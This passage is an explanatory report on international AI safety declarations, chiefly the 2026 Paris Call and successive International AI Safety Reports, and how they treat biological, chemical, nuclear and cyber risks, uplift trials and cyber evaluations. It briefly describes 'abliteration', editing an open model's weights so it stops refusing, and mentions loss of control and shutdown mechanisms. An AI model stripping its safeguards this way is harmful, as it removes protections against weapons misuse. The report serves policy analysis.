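Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 at a meeting outside the summit series. He hosted about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. The Bletchley declaration referred to "biotechnology" and the Seoul one to "chemical or biological weapons", so the Paris Call is the first of these declarations to cover radiological and nuclear dangers by name. It also again lists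 cyber misuse alongside weapons, which the Seoul ministers had not done. The signatories include the company commitments made at Seoul among the efforts they build on, but not the summits in Paris or New Delhi, although France had hosted one of them.

Several of the promises bear on weapons:

- Signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. Much of what a tester learns about a model's help with a pathogen would be too sensitive to publish, so the CBRN part of this record may be thin.
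- Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, during training and internal use as well.
- Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's internal weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, one that the developer has released for download, and it could strip out the protections against questions about weapons.
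- Signatories see value in sharing timely information on serious incidents. Here they name cyber and AI control incidents but not CBRN ones, which they leave to the phrase "other material precursor signals of serious harm".

The Paris Call sets no threshold or deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted the lack of shared risk limits and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, judged that the declaration lacks teeth. The Call supports outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. A common testing method would still improve on Seoul, where each company chose its own, because governments can hardly agree on how much help with a weapon is too much while every developer measures that help differently.

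The list of signatories changed within a day, and the text changed slightly. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society bodies, including SaferAI and Bengio's organisation LawZero. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine countries and nine companies. The Dutch version also added "verification" to the Canadian version's call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

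Even the longer list includes only a fraction of those who signed in New Delhi. Google and Meta are missing, although Google was one of the three companies that had tightened a model's protections over weapons risks in 2025. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 meeting of the G20, which includes both countries.

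## Where does the International AI Safety Report place biological and chemical weapons?

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, continued to cover weapons after governments stopped mentioning them in their summit statements. Every edition has a section on biological weapons, and the two full editions also cover chemical ones. The section always comes fourth, after fake content, manipulation and cyberattacks. The report sorts risks by how the harm comes about, so the section's position is a poor guide to how dangerous the scientists think weapons are.

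### Who writes the report

The countries at Bletchley, along with the EU and the UN, agreed to support the report. Seventy-five experts worked on the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The number rose to 96 for the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and to more than a hundred for the second, by Bengio and colleagues.

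The team also issued two shorter Key Updates in 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reviewed new capabilities and risks. The November update, which has the same title (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and found that it is often uncertain how well they prevent harm.

About thirty governments, the EU, the UN and, since 2025, the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers have "full discretion" over the content. The British government provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The United States nominated a Department of Commerce official to the 2025 panel but is missing from the list of countries in the 2026 edition.

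The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. For example, it describes the choice between restricting biological AI tools and supporting them for medical research, but leaves the decision to governments. This rule may help explain why the report never ranks the risks, since ranking them by severity would come close to telling governments which to tackle first.

### Three categories

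All three editions divide risks into the same categories:

- **Malicious use:** someone deliberately causes harm with AI, for instance by cloning a voice to commit fraud.
- **Malfunctions:** AI causes harm that its user did not intend, for instance when a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented.
- **Systemic risks:** harm comes from the widespread use of AI across society, for instance through job losses.

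The report's categories group together dangers of very unequal severity. Biological weapons are in the same category as deepfake pornography, and loss of control, which some experts think could end in human extinction, is in the same category as a chatbot telling bereaved passengers about a discount that did not exist.

Grouping risks by how they arise helps match them to safeguards. Filters and monitoring can help prevent both fraud and poisoning, while unreliable answers call for better training and testing. But the contents page does not show policymakers which risk could kill the most people.

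The report lists malicious uses roughly in order of the strength of the evidence. In the interim edition, Bengio described a range from "relatively well-evidenced" misuse, such as scams, to misuse that some experts thought might occur in the coming years. He made a similar distinction across all three categories in the 2025 edition, listing scams, bias and privacy violations among the established harms. He wrote that evidence was only "gradually emerging" for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Weapons therefore come last among malicious uses mainly because nobody has documented an AI-enabled attack with one.

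### From thirteen subjects to eight

The categories have stayed the same, but their contents have changed. The page counts below come from the contents pages.

| Edition | Risk subjects (malicious use, malfunctions, systemic) | Title of the weapons section | Share of the risk chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 13 (4, 3, 6) | Dual use science risks | about 2 of 27 pages (7%) |
| January 2025 | 13 (4, 3, 6) | Biological and chemical attacks | 9 of 96 pages (9%) |
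| February 2026 | 8 (4, 2, 2) | Biological and chemical risks | 7 of 52 pages (13%) |

The interim edition made the most cautious claims about weapons. It said that general-purpose AI for biology did not present "a clear current threat", though future threats were hard to rule out. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, citing insufficient scientific work. Even so, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, a member of the advisory panel, recorded his view that the tone of the whole report was excessively negative. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

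The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy, which covers over-reliance on AI and the effects of companion apps.

In his foreword to that edition, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation", without saying who was consulted. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. High uncertainty is a reason to study frontier risks, but it does not make them worse than the others. Researchers still had not solved the problems that the writers dropped. A year earlier, they had reported new and subtler forms of bias.

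Bengio and colleagues also justify the narrower scope by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. They summarise those risks as misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. Their summary omits biotechnology, which the declaration named next to cybersecurity, although the edition gives each of the two subjects seven pages.

The weapons section shrank by two pages between the full editions. Its share in the table grew only because the later edition dropped so much other material. Among the seven subjects that both editions cover, the share for weapons fell from 18% to 16%.

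Page share is a weak measure for other reasons too. A subject may need more space because it is technical or disputed, and charts and boxes also take up space. The longest risk section in 2025, at eleven pages, was on the environment, and the report dropped it a year later. The report also discusses weapons outside the risk chapter, for instance in its passages on safeguards and on models that anyone can download.

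### Why nuclear and radiological weapons are missing

In the 2025 edition, Bengio acknowledged that AI also poses risks concerning nuclear and radiological weapons, but set them aside. He wrote that the materials for chemical and biological weapons are relatively easy to obtain and that information about them is widely available. He considered AI less likely to widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons because their materials are hard to acquire. He also mentioned the danger that states might let AI systems decide on nuclear launches, but treated most military uses as outside the report's scope.

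Bengio's argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because a chatbot's advice can't replace fissile material. It is weaker for radiological weapons, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. The radiological field was also the only one in which Amazon's trial found material uplift. The participants did not have to obtain anything, so the result doesn't refute Bengio's argument, but it suggests that the field is worth testing.

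Bengio also said that biological weapons had "taken centre stage" at the AI safety summits. That description fits the British preparations for Bletchley and the ministers' statement at Seoul better than it fits the Bletchley Declaration, and the Paris summit soon made it out of date.

### What the evidence shows

By January 2025 the evidence of danger had grown, but almost all of it concerned written advice. Earlier studies had found that plans made with AI models were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. When OpenAI later tested its model o1, evaluators rated the model's plans above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and the plans included details they could not find online. OpenAI raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

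The evidence had two large gaps. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, the people who worry governments most. Nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help. Bengio wrote that this second gap left the credibility of the risk open to substantial debate.

In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put biological risk first among five areas with significant new evidence, ahead of cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. They wrote that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested". By then several companies had added safeguards as a precaution.

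The 2026 edition reports that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The test measured tacit knowledge rather than the ability to carry out laboratory work.

Uplift studies gave mixed results. In one published by Anthropic, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues note that these were small, had potentially unrepresentative participants and became outdated quickly as models improved. Because a realistic experiment could breach national security law or the treaties against these weapons, researchers test similar but harmless tasks and have to guess how far the results apply to real ones.

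A much larger experiment came out in the same month as the 2026 edition, too late for the writers to use. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use both the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus.

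Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could not detect a moderate effect and does not prove that AI gives no help. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to more than double. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and tended to get further before failing. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

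The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large benefit. It can't show how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help, or how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training. It does show that a high score on a written test is weak evidence of success in the laboratory, which is a good reason to read the 72% and 94% figures cautiously.

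### The system-safety objection

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published a critique, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), days after the first full edition came out. He objects that the report's writers list risks without discussing how complete the list is or how they chose it. Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, rules and surrounding organisation. On this view, nobody can call an AI model safe or unsafe in isolation.

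Dobbe also argues that the report confuses safety with reliability. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still do grave harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Flying can be safe even when weather forecasts are unreliable, because pilots are trained for sudden changes. He also objects to describing malfunctions as harm that users did not intend. Developers can often foresee such failures, so defining them by what users intended may shift responsibility away from the people best able to prevent them.

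His complaint about the report's choice of risks is sound, and the 2026 edition only partly addresses it. That edition states a criterion, the frontier of capabilities, but applies it loosely. It still covers job losses but drops bias, though both come from AI that people already use every day.

Dobbe's charge of a purely technical outlook is less convincing for weapons. Besides the model itself, the International AI Safety Report repeatedly discusses the equipment and skills an attacker would need and the companies that sell DNA and screen their orders. The 2026 edition added disease surveillance, better laboratory security and a separate section on making society more resilient. Shalaleh Rismani, one of that edition's core writers, had written with Dobbe on hazard analysis. Dobbe doesn't discuss individual risks, so his critique doesn't address whether weapons get too much or too little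 attention.

### The neglect of chemical weapons

The section title in both full editions includes "Biological and chemical", but most of the evidence is biological, a weakness the writers themselves point out. Bengio warned in 2025 that AI risk assessments often concentrate on pandemics and overlook the spread of chemical weapons and toxins. A year later, Bengio and colleagues again found that chemical risks had received less attention.

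The usual defence for leaving chemistry largely untested is that the worst biological attack would be far worse, because an infectious disease, unlike a chemical, can spread on its own. That only justifies giving biology more attention. Attackers have used chemical weapons within living memory, including against commuters on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amazon's later trial is an exception to the lack of chemical testing, but it covered only one company's model.

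### The UN panel

Bengio and colleagues defend their narrower scope partly by saying that it complements the work of others, above all the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Desmarais (2026) reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the Assembly did so over American opposition. Given those dates, the panel had published nothing when the narrower edition appeared.

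Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), followed on 1 July. The panel's mandate, like that of Bengio's team, rules out prescribing policy, but the panel covers a much broader subject. UN News (2026) listed economic effects, the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety among its topics, and the panel also discusses AI's benefits at length.

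The executive summary barely mentions weapons. In it, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that novices may misuse AI in fields from fraud to "biotechnology". The governments at Bletchley used the same word, and neither passage names a weapon.

The two reports partly complement each other. The UN panel covers the environment and human rights, which Bengio's team dropped or reduced, while Bengio's team covers weapons in detail. But the panel's executive summary mentions neither privacy nor copyright. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which may give a fuller account.

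The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and several other members have written for or advised his report. This overlap should make it easier to divide the work, but it also makes agreement between the two assessments weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Cyberattacks overtake the evidence

The 2026 edition gave cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons equal space, but since then the evidence on cyberattacks has grown much faster. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues still saw "significant weaknesses" in AI's ability to carry out a full attack without human guidance. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The institute had estimated in February that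 the length of cyber task models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months.

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated network, unaided, in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The models also have limits on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest class.

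If the report allocated space by strength of evidence, cyberattacks would now deserve more than biological and chemical weapons. There is still a case for treating them equally, because a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and because evidence about weapons takes longer to gather. Testers can check whether a new model can attack a simulated network soon after the model is ready, whereas Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks, a laboratory and 153 volunteers, and the models they tested were no longer the best available by the time they published.
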